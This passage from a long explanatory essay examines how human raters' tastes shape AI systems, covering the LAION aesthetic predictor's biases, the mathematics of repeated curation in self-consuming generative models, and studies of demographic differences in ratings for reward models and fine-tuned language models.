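Taylor and colleagues describe the result as an "imperial gaze", a preference for Western art and for the Japanese art that Westerners have long admired. The museum figures support this less clearly than Taylor and colleagues suggest. Greek and Roman art is central to the Western tradition, yet it had the lowest median of any department, and European medieval art had no high scores either. These departments contain many statues, vessels and other objects, as do several of the non-Western ones. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for two-dimensional, figurative art may explain part of the gap. To separate culture from medium, they would need to compare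 paintings from different cultures, such as Persian and European miniatures.

WikiArt avoids some of this problem because most of its images are of paintings. In that dataset, 11.7% of cityscapes, 4.9% of portraits and 3.8% of landscapes scored at least 6.5, but only 0.6% of illustrations and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings did. Among styles, 5.9% of Realist works passed, compared with 0.5% of Cubist works and 0.1% of Pop Art.

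Much of the pass rate for cityscapes comes from two painters of French street scenes. Édouard Cortès had 208 of 214 works above the cut-off, and Antoine Blanchard had 168 of 170. If WikiArt classifies all of these works as cityscapes, the pass rate for the remaining cityscapes is about 3.9%, almost the same as for landscapes. The gap between realistic and abstract art doesn't depend on these two painters, since no abstract painting passed.

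### Tracing the predictor's origins

An audit can show a pattern in the scores but not where it came from, so Taylor and colleagues also carried out a trace ethnography, which uses the documents people left behind to reconstruct how they built something. They used LAION's announcement, the code and data repositories, the research paper on AVA, and a ten-minute video in which Schuhmann explains the predictor. The video was unlisted on YouTube, and they found it only by searching LAION's Discord server. It led them to LAION-Logos, which had one sentence of documentation and ratings from 18 volunteers.

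The documents show that Schuhmann made several important choices by eye. More complex models predicted the human ratings with slightly lower error, but he preferred the images that a linear model ranked highest. He also said that, to his "subjective taste", it was best to include every dataset once. Taylor and colleagues read this as weighting the datasets equally. But if each image counted once, the larger datasets had more influence, because AVA supplied about 60% of the 428,632 training images, SAC about 34% and LAION-Logos about 6%.

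Schuhmann encouraged other people to improve the predictor with larger datasets and newer models, and asked for volunteers to redo the data preparation because he could no longer find his "ugly code". By January 2026 LAION had not released a replacement, though researchers were still using the predictor to choose training data and grade image generators.

The three datasets also measured different things. SAC raters said how much they liked an image. AVA's voters judged photographs as entries in themed contests, so a 6 in a contest about fear isn't directly comparable to a 6 in one about sunsets. The AVA paper reports that photos in contests with negative themes tended to score lower. A predictor trained on the raw averages could learn to give lower scores to frightening images even if they were excellent entries.

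AVA did have enough ratings to show disagreement, about 210 per photo. Its creators found that the photos with the most divided votes were often unconventional. Schuhmann's predictor used only each photo's average rating, so it discarded this information as well.

### Whose taste was it?

The chain from volunteers to predictor to training data is well documented. Caldas Vianna (2023) argued in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste* that "a very select group of people" shaped it. It is much harder to say which group caused which bias.

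The contest photographers are the strongest alternative to the SAC volunteers as an explanation for the filter's taste. They supplied most of the training images, and a preference for realistic landscapes, streets and portraits fits people who enter photo contests better than it fits the SAC raters, who reportedly liked fantasy and the esoteric. The two groups have similar backgrounds, so demographics don't show which had more influence. Buschek and Thorp checked dpchallenge.com's 50 most active reviewers, and 95% of the 41 who gave a location were in the United States, Canada or Europe. Photographic taste can't fully explain the filter's preferences, however, because Hokusai's prints score well and look nothing like photographs, though their subject matter may have helped their scores.

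*ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Baidu, observes that the LAION predictor gives disproportionately high scores to AI-generated pictures, and attributes this to the predictor's training data. SAC, the part of that data that consists of generated images, is a plausible source of the bias, but the Baidu team did not test this by removing SAC.

CLIP may also have introduced biases, since the predictor can only use distinctions that CLIP's embedding makes. LAION had already used CLIP to discard web images that matched their captions poorly. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited the same kind of filter on another large web dataset and found that it removed material about LGBTQ+ people and non-Western countries at higher rates. Such a filter could explain why LAION-5B contained few of these images, but it can't by itself explain why the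 ones that survived were less likely to reach 6.5, because Taylor and colleagues compared only survivors. That difference would have to come from bias in the embedding or in the ratings.

The caption results have another weakness. The predictor scores the image without reading the caption, so a word like "woman" matters only as far as it describes the picture. LAION-5B takes its captions from alt text, the descriptions that websites attach to images, and Buschek and Thorp show that many site owners write these for search engines. A shop may label a photo of a woman with the name of a dress, while an artist selling a print may call it "portrait of a woman".

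The mix of websites changes with the score. The 25 most common sites supply 36% of the images scoring 4.5 and above, but 52% of those scoring 6.5 and above. Sites for independent artists and photographers, such as DeviantArt and 500px, are more prominent in the higher-scoring group. If these sites mention women in captions more often than shops do, the PMI would be positive even if the predictor treated pictures of women and men identically. Comparing captions within each site would help rule this out.

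Researchers could test the SAC raters' influence directly. LAION published the first predictor, which learned from SAC alone, and camenduru's *improved-aesthetic-predictor*, a public copy of the later code, includes a version trained only on AVA and the logos. Researchers could score the museum and WikiArt images with both and compare the results with those of the combined model that Taylor and colleagues audited. Because the scales differ, they would have to compare the top-ranked images instead of applying the 6.5 cutoff to every model. If the realistic streets and landscapes ranked first only when the training data included AVA, the photographers would be the likely cause. If they ranked first under every version, the cause could be CLIP or a taste that both groups share, and the researchers would need a different embedding to tell which.

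### Newer scorers

As a remedy, Caldas Vianna proposes recruiting more varied raters, including people outside rich countries and people who don't use image generators, assuming they would produce a different filter. Taylor and colleagues doubt that any single score for beauty can work. They would have developers measure describable properties instead, and they suggest that the LAION predictor comes closer to measuring photorealism than quality.

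Developers have mostly kept the single score and tried to improve it. Baidu built its own aesthetic model by asking raters which of two images looked more pleasing and telling them to use no other criterion. It uses the model's scores to filter its training images and to sample high-scoring ones more often. Comparing pairs means raters no longer need a shared scale, but the scores still reflect only what they like.

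A preference for pleasant images can conflict with what a user requested. In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) edited pictures of faces to show different emotions and tested whether scoring models could pick the one that matched a prompt. When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3, a recent reward model for images, picked the happy face 81% of the time. BLIP, a model without preference training, picked the angry face 96% of the time. The two models differ in other ways, so the raters may not be responsible for the whole gap. HPSv2, an earlier reward model in the same series as HPSv3, did considerably better than its successor, picking the angry face 70% of the time.

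## What repeated selection does to a generative model

Midjourney gives users four pictures for each prompt and lets them pick one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the pictures they picked. A model trained on that dataset learns from their choices, and its own pictures may later go through the same selection. In the bone marrow and LAION cases, raters' judgments shaped one round of training. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens over many rounds. A slight preference can eventually eliminate every other kind of output, unless real data keeps entering the training set.

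### One pick out of K

In their model, the generator produces K items independently, a person picks one, and the next generator trains on the picks. Let p(x) be the probability that the current generator produces item x, and let r(x) measure how much raters like it. The chance that a rater picks x from a set is

P(pick x) = exp(r(x)) / (sum of exp(r) over all K items)

With two items, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. An item can appear in any of the K places, so its share of the picks is K times p(x) times its average chance of beating K − 1 rivals. If the next generator reproduces the picks exactly, then

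p_next(x) = p(x) · E[K · exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + sum of exp(r) over the K − 1 rivals)]

where E averages over the possible rivals. The factor after p(x) can't exceed K, so with two candidates no item can more than double its probability in one round.

For large K the formula becomes much simpler. Divide the top and bottom of the fraction by K. The rivals' sum turns into the average of exp(r) over everything the generator produces, and x's own term in the denominator becomes negligible. This leaves

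p_next(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)) / E[exp(r)]

Each round multiplies an item's probability by exp(r(x)) and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. If the labelers' tastes stay the same for t rounds, the final probability is proportional to p₀(x) · exp(t · r(x)), where p₀ is the original generator.

RLHF's ideal result, which multiplies each original probability by exp(r/β), has the same shape. It is the model q that maximizes

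E_q[r(x)] − β · KL(q ‖ p₀)

The first term is the average reward of the new model's output. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from p₀ and is the average of log(q(x)/p₀(x)) over that output. To see why, let q* be that result rescaled to total 1. The objective then equals a constant minus β · KL(q ‖ q*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is largest when q = q*.

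Comparing the two results gives β = 1/t, so ten rounds of picking have the same effect as RLHF with β = 0.1, even though nobody trained a reward model or chose a penalty. Each further round weakens the implied penalty. The match is exact only when K is large, tastes stay fixed, data is unlimited and the generator reproduces the picks perfectly.

### Ten rounds of a slight preference

Suppose a generator produces each of two equally valid styles half the time, and raters prefer the first 55:45. With large K, each round multiplies the odds of the first style by 55/45. After ten rounds the odds are about 7.4 to 1, so the first style makes up about 88% of the output. RLHF with β = 0.1 produced the same 88:12 split from the same preference.

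With K = 2, many pairs contain the same style twice and give the rater no real choice. If the first style's share is a, its share in the next round is

a² + 2a(1 − a) · 0.55 = a + 0.1 · a(1 − a)

The share rises from 50% to 52.5% in the first round and reaches 73% after ten.

Now suppose that half of each round's training data is real and split equally between the two styles. With K = 2, the first style's share, a, stops rising when 0.25 + 0.5 · (a + 0.1 · a(1 − a)) equals a, at about 52.5%. The table shows the first style's share in all four cases.

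| Round | Picks only, large K | Picks only, K = 2 | Half real, large K | Half real, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55.0% | 52.5% | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 73.2% | 62.3% | 54.8% | 52.4% |
| 10 | 88.2% | 73.3% | 54.9% | 52.5% |
| 20 | 98.2% | 88.5% | 54.9% | 52.5% |

Choosing from pairs only slows the drift, by roughly half. Real data stops it, but a small amount still leaves a large imbalance. If a tenth of the data were real, the first style would settle at about 69% with K = 2 and 79% with large K.

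These figures assume that every rater leans slightly toward the first style. Suppose instead that 55% of raters always pick the first style when they can, and the other 45% always pick the second. With pairs, the result is the same. With large K, practically every set contains both styles, so each rater finds a favorite and the first style stays at 55% in every later round. A minority style can therefore survive if some raters always choose it, but it slowly disappears if all raters mildly prefer the other. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the K-choice model to raters with different preferences, and again finds that real or other reference data helps stabilize the model.

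### Rising reward, shrinking variety

Ferbach and colleagues also proved results that don't need a large K. With at least two candidates, and with no real data, the average of exp(r) rises in each round by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var[exp(r)] / exp(r_max)

Here Var is the variance across the generator's output and r_max is the highest reward the original generator could reach. The gain is largest when the items differ most in appeal. Likewise, in the two-style example, the first style gains 2.5 percentage points per round at 50:50 but only 0.9 points at 90:10.

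The average reward can't exceed the maximum, so its gains shrink toward zero, and the variance of the reward shrinks with them. If the original generator had some chance of producing top-reward items, the repeatedly retrained model ends up producing only those, in their original proportions. Variety therefore remains only among items that raters like exactly equally. Repeated selection also can't introduce anything that the original generator never produced.

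The theorem holds whatever the reward measures, so raters can steer a generator toward a familiar cell color as surely as toward correct nuclei.

Ferbach and colleagues also analyzed training on a mixture of real and curated synthetic data, where λ is the ratio of synthetic to real. They proved that if the generator starts out matching the real data, the average of exp(r) stays above its real-data level, so curation still shifts the output toward what raters like. They also proved that if λ is below 1/(K − 1), no item ever becomes more than 1/(1 − λ(K − 1)) times as probable as it is in the real data. With K = 2 and a quarter of the data synthetic (λ = 1/3), this limit is 1.5.

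With four candidates, as on Midjourney, that guarantee applies only if less than a quarter of the training data is synthetic. The half-real example with K = 2 just misses the condition but still settles at 52.5%, so a loop can be stable without meeting it. Real data also preserves only the variety it contains, as with the dark bone marrow cells.

### Experiments with a classifier as the rater

To test the theory, Ferbach and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. They started with a generator trained on the dataset's 50,000 training images. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 new images, and the researchers kept 2,500 for retraining. If each image entered one comparison, they picked one from every 20.

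An image classifier served as the rater. In one experiment, an image's reward was five times the classifier's estimated probability that it showed an airplane. Over ten rounds of retraining, the output collapsed to airplanes. The theory predicts this, but the preference was extreme. Given an obvious airplane and an obvious cat, such a rater would pick the airplane more than 99% of the time.

In another experiment, the reward depended only on how confident the classifier was, whatever class it chose. The class shares still became more unequal over successive rounds, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Precision, which measures how close images come to real ones, went up. Someone checking images one at a time could have concluded that the generator was improving and missed the change in class shares.

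When Ferbach and colleagues repeated the confidence experiment with two-thirds real data, the class shares stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose before leveling off. These experiments test the mechanism rather than human behavior, so they can't show how quickly people's preferences would narrow a generator's output.

People's tastes may also change as they see more generated images. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this to the K-choice model by moving the raters' preferences slightly toward the generator's average output after each round. Without real data, any item with a large enough head start can take over, and the raters come to prefer it, so asking them whether they like the output would not reveal the problem.

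They also tested this on CIFAR-10 with simulated raters. When the raters initially preferred airplanes, the airplane share rose from about 10% to over 95% within 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90% real data, the shares stayed close to equal in both cases.

Using half real data was less effective here than in the two-style example, because the simulated preference was much stronger. Wei and colleagues tracked frogs, horses, ships and trucks, each of which made up 10% of the real data. After 20 rounds of a loop that started with a preference for airplanes, their shares were between 5.9% and 7.7% with half real data, and between 9.7% and 11.3% with 80% real data.

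The choice of real data mattered too. Wei and colleagues used real data that favored these four classes, and kept each above 8% with only a third of the training data real. Their method assumes the developer already knows which classes need protection. A developer who doesn't realize that raters dislike a valid style would have no reason to add more of it.

For large K and fixed tastes, Wei and colleagues give an exact formula for where the loop settles:

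p(x) = (1 − η) · p_real(x) · Z / (Z − η · exp(r(x)))

Here η is the synthetic share of the training data and Z is the average of exp(r) in the final output. The original formula also has a separate factor for the strength of the preference, which is included in r here. As η approaches 0, the final output approaches the real data. As η approaches 1, the denominator for the best-liked items approaches 0 and those items come to dominate the output. With η = 0.5 and the 55:45 preference, the formula gives the 54.9% in the table.

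Wei and colleagues' general proof that the loop settles in one place is much less practical, because it requires η to be below a threshold that shrinks rapidly as preferences get stronger. At the preference strength in their experiments, the threshold is less than one synthetic item in ten billion. They acknowledge that the condition is conservative, and their own loops were stable with far more synthetic data.

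### Selection can also prevent collapse

Leaving synthetic data unfiltered also carries risks, including model collapse, the decline that can follow when models train repeatedly on generated data. One cause is that samples can miss rare types of output. If a type makes up 1% of a generator's output, a sample of 100 items will miss it about 37% of the time, and a model trained only on that sample may never produce it again. Errors can also build up as each model reproduces its predecessor's mistakes and adds more.

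Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Model Collapse* that selection can counter this even when the checker is imperfect. They trained a small model on 200,000 examples to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. Its answers were within 1% of the correct values 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was that accurate 60.4% of the time. But the model often couldn't identify a good answer it had produced, and the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate only 19.2% of the time.

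Feng and colleagues then used the generator's answers to train new models. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the generator. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. When the checker kept every correct answer but let through roughly half of the wrong ones, a new model could still match the generator at 10 million examples.

Their theory helps explain this tolerance. Suppose that a generator labels items as one of two classes and is wrong with probability e. A checker keeps correct labels with probability φ and wrong labels with probability ψ. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones in the kept data when

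(1 − e) · φ > e · ψ, or equivalently e < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

For a checker that keeps 80% of correct labels and 40% of wrong ones, the threshold is a generator error rate of two-thirds. If the generator were wrong 60% of the time, 57% of the labels the checker kept would still be correct. Feng and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and certain assumptions about its distribution, a simple classifier becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below the threshold and always wrong if it is above.

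In this simplified version, the checker makes mistakes at the same rate for both classes, so its mistakes are more like noise than rater bias. The theorem also addresses accuracy but not variety. A checker that rejected every answer in an unusual but valid style could still produce an accurate classifier.

Selecting good text also takes a different skill from generating it. In a news-summary experiment, Feng and colleagues used the language model Llama 3 to select summaries written by the older Llama 2. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but its selections were about as useful for training as random ones. Choosing the summaries closest to human-written references worked best. A model trained on the closest 12.5% beat one trained on the full set of human summaries, although selecting them required those human summaries.

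These experiments covered one round of selection. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated accept/reject filtering and found that it can help at first and do harm later. In its mathematical model, the generator estimates some unknown quantities, and a checker accepts data that fits its slightly wrong assumptions about them. Filtering removes random error, but each round also pulls the generator's estimates toward those assumptions.

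Suppose the true value is 10, the checker believes it is 11, and the generator starts at 6. If each round halves the distance to 11, the next four estimates are 8.5, 9.75, 10.38 and 10.69. The error falls from 4 to 0.25 in two rounds and then grows toward 1. A developer who stopped after two rounds would see only improvement. Yi and colleagues proved that the estimate converges on the checker's belief as the amount of accepted data grows. A stricter checker makes the estimate converge faster, but on the same value.

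They found similar early gains with handwritten digits. They trained a generator on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its output that a checker rated most realistic. The generator improved substantially and then leveled off, while unfiltered retraining made it much worse. Its best score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, was 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. But the checker had learned from those same 60,000 images, so its ratings carried information from real data. Weaker checkers led to an earlier plateau or a decline.

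Yi and colleagues kept the top 10% of samples for each digit, because otherwise the digits that were easiest to draw would have dominated. The confidence experiment on CIFAR-10 had no such quota, and the share of each class drifted. Quotas can protect categories that a developer has labeled, but not unlabeled variation within a category, such as an unusual way of writing a 7.

### When models train on each other's output

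Images and text from many generators circulate online, so a model may train on another model's output as well as its own. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies pairs of such models. It proves that, under some standard mathematical assumptions and with enough real data in both training sets, the pair settles into a single stable state. In that state, giving one model more human-curated data can make it worse by its own users' standards.

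A made-up example shows how. Raters of a captioning model pick captions that are more accurate but much less detailed. Their picks push accuracy up by 1 unit and detail down by 2. An image generator trains on the captions, and the captioning model trains on the resulting images. Through this loop, 60% of any change in detail carries over to accuracy and 60% of any change in accuracy carries over to detail. The pair settles where

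accuracy = 1 + 0.6 · detail

detail = −2 + 0.6 · accuracy

At the solution, accuracy is about −0.3 and detail is about −2.2, compared with zero for both before curation. The raters favored accurate captions in every round, but accuracy still fell because the loss of detail fed back through the other model. Without this feedback, accuracy would have risen by 1.

Zhang and colleagues give their own text-and-image example of such a reversal, but with the numbers they chose, the models would never reach the stable state. One kind of deviation from it changes sign and grows by about 64% on each pass through the two models. Their image experiment is better evidence.

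In that experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained two generators on CIFAR-10, one for simulated users who liked warm colors and one for users who liked cool colors. At first, half of each model's training data was real and half was curated. They then added curated images to the warm model's training set, raising the curated share from 50% to 60%. The added images made the warm model's output better suited to its own users when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model. In a setup with a larger share from the cool model, they made the output worse. Some of the added images came from the cool model, so adding curated images also added more that suited users who liked cool colors.

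The extra images also reduced the real share from 50% to 40%, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of curation from that of a smaller real share. The simulated users judged only color, and some models ended up producing almost monochrome images. Zhang and colleagues describe the experiments as "stress tests and existence proofs". The experiments show that more curation doesn't always help, but they don't show how often it backfires in practice.

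People can also manipulate the loop by picking items that genuine users dislike. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) shows that adding real data does not always prevent the damage.

A narrow test may miss how training on another model's data changes a model. Zhang and colleagues also paired two small language models, one that summarized long articles and one that paraphrased short texts, and trained each entirely on the other's data. Each model's scores on its usual task barely changed, but its scores on the other's type of text rose.

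## Whether raters from different groups produce different models

The simulated raters in those experiments differed because researchers had programmed some to like warm colors and others to like cool ones. Real raters differ in age, politics, dialect and country, and it is less obvious that these differences affect the finished model. Some researchers have compared how groups rate the same items, others have compared how reward models score different kinds of text, and a few have compared how models behave after training on one group's ratings.

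Groups that rate differently don't necessarily produce different models. If one group rates every answer one point higher than another group, both rank the answers in the same order, and a reward model trained on comparisons would learn the same thing from either group.

### The raters behind InstructGPT

InstructGPT was an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF to follow general instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes its raters as a team of about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI. OpenAI chose them partly for how often they agreed with its researchers about which answers were better and which texts were sensitive, with a rough cut-off of 75% agreement. It couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognize. Only 19 people answered a later survey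 about their backgrounds, so the team's make-up is only partly known. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the raters came from a range of backgrounds but were more likely to be White and American.

The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second team, from the same vendors but not screened, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening probably doesn't explain the first team's agreement.

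An agreement rate says little about whether a minority has different tastes. If a share q of raters picks the more popular of two answers, two randomly chosen raters agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

For 72.6% agreement, q, the share of judgments that match the majority's answer, is about 84%. The other 16% could be random slips spread across the whole team, or they could come from six or seven contractors who consistently prefer the answer everyone else rejects.

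OpenAI also split its raters into five groups, trained reward models on the judgments of four groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% for raters in the training groups to 69.6% for those in the held-out group, so the models had learned more than the quirks of individual raters. But the groups apparently weren't based on background, so the test can't show whether people unlike the contractors would have chosen differently.

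### Different groups, different ratings

Research on offensive language gives clearer evidence that raters' backgrounds affect their labels. In two online studies, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compared people's ratings of toxicity with their identities and beliefs. More conservative raters, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A filter trained on their labels could therefore let through insults to Black people and remove some posts written in African American English.

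Most projects use three to five raters per conversation. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the United States to judge the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a "yes" to any of them counted as rating the conversation unsafe. About 33% of the ratings were unsafe and just over 60% were safe.

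*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analyzed these ratings together with a larger companion set from the United States and India. The effects of raters' race, gender and age depended on one another and on the conversation, for example on how harmful it was. Comparing all women with all men could therefore miss a difference that appears only among, say, younger women of one ethnic group.

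A quality check can change which groups are represented among the raters. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. By their counts, this removed 14 of 61 men and 5 of 62 women. The men may have been less careful, but a rater who sincerely thought all 350 conversations were safe would have looked the same as one who wasn't reading them.

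### More raters, but similar answers to choose from

Later projects recruited many more people. PRISM, released in 2024, has 1,500 raters, and Community Alignment, released in 2025, has 3,603 from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares both with HH, an earlier dataset of judgments about helpful and harmless answers.

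| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

The last row matters most for comparing groups. Each PRISM prompt has only one rater, so two PRISM raters who prefer different kinds of answer were also judging different answers. The 2,582 shared prompts in Community Alignment let researchers see how people disagree about the same choice.

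A wide range of raters isn't enough if the answers they choose between are all alike. Before building the dataset, Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each person chose among four answers to everyday prompts. Some answers were written to reflect traditional or secular values, and others to stress security or self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the 21 language models they tested answered in English almost entirely from the secular and self-expressive side, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

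Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some users would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all four candidate answers are secular, a user who wants a religious one still has to pick from them, and the stored choice does not record that preference. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers in the usual way, only 15% of sets contained at least one that leaned traditional. Asking one model for four answers representing "diverse values" raised this to 60%.

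They then tested whether training on a rater's choices would pass the rater's preference on to a model. An AI judge stood in for the rater and always chose the answer closer to one fixed value, such as traditional values. With the original PRISM answers, which came from 21 models, the judge rated the fine-tuned model closer to that value than the untrained version only about half the time, as expected by chance. With the more varied answers, the fine-tuned model won roughly 70 to 90% of the time. The same judge chose the training answers and graded the results, so the test doesn't show that people would notice the change. But the judge's preference was much more consistent than any human group's would be, and it still didn't affect the model when the answers were too similar.

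RLHF with a single reward model also tends to make a model's output more uniform, according to *VALUEFLOW* (2026). The output can therefore look the same whether the raters agreed, never had a real choice, or training averaged out their differences.

### Reward models and African American Language

Dialect can be used to test reward models for group bias. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), their preferred name for African American English, and on what they call White Mainstream English. They started with 1,843 prompts from a standard test set, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They then used software to translate the prompts and answers into AAL, with ten grammar rules and ten pronunciation rules that AAL speakers had checked. The translation was meant to preserve the content, so a fair reward model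 should still score the preferred answer higher.

All 17 reward models were less accurate in African American Language (AAL) than in mainstream English. The average drop was 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model favored a refusal when the question was in mainstream English, but favored an answer that supplied a PIN when the question was in AAL.

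The models also gave the AAL versions of answers lower scores than the mainstream English versions. Mire and colleagues measured the gap with Cohen's d, which divides an average difference by a measure of its spread, and found moderate to large values, from 0.44 to 1.03. Even when the prompt was in AAL, all 17 models scored a mainstream answer higher. Training on such scores would teach a chatbot to reply in mainstream English, though not every AAL speaker would mind. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers found a chatbot that used AAL less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

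The gap was much less consistent in text that people had written. Mire and colleagues also used 2,365 AAL texts, mostly from Twitter, each paired with a human translation into mainstream English. Six reward models significantly favored the mainstream version, nine favored the AAL version, and two showed no clear preference. Some of the gap in the software's translations may therefore be a penalty for awkward writing. When AAL speakers judged earlier output from the pronunciation rules, they rated its meaning 4.69 out of 5 but its naturalness only 3.01. The human-written texts are also an imperfect test, because they are mostly social media posts with no prompt, which reward models aren't built to score.

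It is even harder to say how much of the bias came from raters. Mire and colleagues found little AAL in the datasets used to train the reward models, so raters had few chances to penalize it. A model may handle AAL badly because its training data contained little of it, or because it learned prejudices from web text before any rater was involved. Some of the "preferred" answers in the test set weren't chosen by people, since its creators had paired a strong model's answer with a weak one's. The toxicity ratings in *Annotators with Attitudes* make rater bias plausible wherever AAL appears, but measuring it would require keeping the model and the texts the same and changing only the raters.

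### Models trained on separate groups' ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, came close to that experiment. They recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender, drawn at random from a pool of 1,761. The answers came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes instructed to answer as, for example, "someone who believes in patriarchy". Raters judged each answer's toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

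The groups did rate differently. Ali and colleagues report that men rated answers "18% less toxic" than women did, but this figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82, so the gap is smaller than it sounds. If 50% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of men would. The odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% greater for conservatives than for liberals, and 44% greater for Black raters than for White raters. Country made no significant difference on any of the five scales.

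To see whether these differences reached a model, Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven small open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without building a separate reward model. For each pair, it minimizes

−log σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected))

Here σ is the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to a difference in scores. The score s(y) is the logarithm of how much more probable answer y has become since training started. The loss falls when the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. The loss depends only on which answer got the higher rating, so a group's general leniency should largely cancel out. The models would differ only if the groups ranked answers differently.

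OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Models trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware answers 4.9 percentage points more often than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The difference between White and Black raters' models was 4.6 points. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than those trained on men's. That difference is about a seventh of the 0.242 reduction from training on everyone's toxicity ratings.

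These results are the most direct evidence that group differences can persist after training, but they don't show which model is better, because GPT-4o-mini, not the raters, judged emotional awareness. Black raters might find the model trained on their group's ratings more emotionally aware than the other one. Asking each group to rate both models' answers would show whether they do.

The differences might also come partly from chance. The 138 Black raters judged five answers each, which gave at most 690 ratings per question from that group, too few to cover the 1,761 answers. The models being compared therefore learned from partly different answers as well as different people. Results were consistent across the seven base models, but all seven used the same sets of ratings, so a chance difference in those sets would affect every model. A useful check would be to split one group at random,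 train a model on each half, and measure how much the two models differ.

### The scale and the handling of disagreement

Ali and colleagues also varied what they did with the toxicity ratings before training. The choice often mattered more than whose ratings they used.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| All ratings, three-point scale | −0.225 |
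| All ratings, two-point scale | −0.198 |
| Average rating per answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating per answer | −0.158 |
| One rating per answer, chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

The five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than the two-point scale. But raters never used the shorter scales. Ali and colleagues made them afterward by merging categories and, for the two-point version, dropping neutral ratings. The comparison therefore shows how much discarding detail weakened the reduction in toxicity, but not how people would answer a yes-or-no question.

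Keeping all ratings worked 53% better than majority voting, which Ali and colleagues take as evidence that disagreement carries useful information. The amount of data also complicates this interpretation, because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers and the unanimous set kept only about 15%. Majority voting was unusually difficult here, since an answer had about three raters on average and five possible ratings. There was often no majority, and ties were broken at random, which probably explains why the result was so close to that of one randomly chosen rating.

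Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though, like majority voting, it stores only one rating per answer. So the number of ratings can't explain the whole advantage over majority voting. But an average moves the stored rating only partway toward the minority's view, so it doesn't preserve that view either.

### What a majority vote discards

Suppose 70% of raters accept an item and 30% reject it. A majority vote labels the item "accept", the same label it would get if everybody had accepted it. If the same 30% of people object to a thousand such items, the training data may contain a thousand acceptances and no record of their objections. As with a shared bias, adding raters only makes the majority more certain to win.

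The simplest remedy is to store the full distribution, here 70% accept and 30% reject. A developer can then prefer an item that 95% of raters accept, which a majority vote would have treated as equal. The stored percentages help only if training uses them, since a filter that keeps everything above 50% gives the same result as a majority vote.

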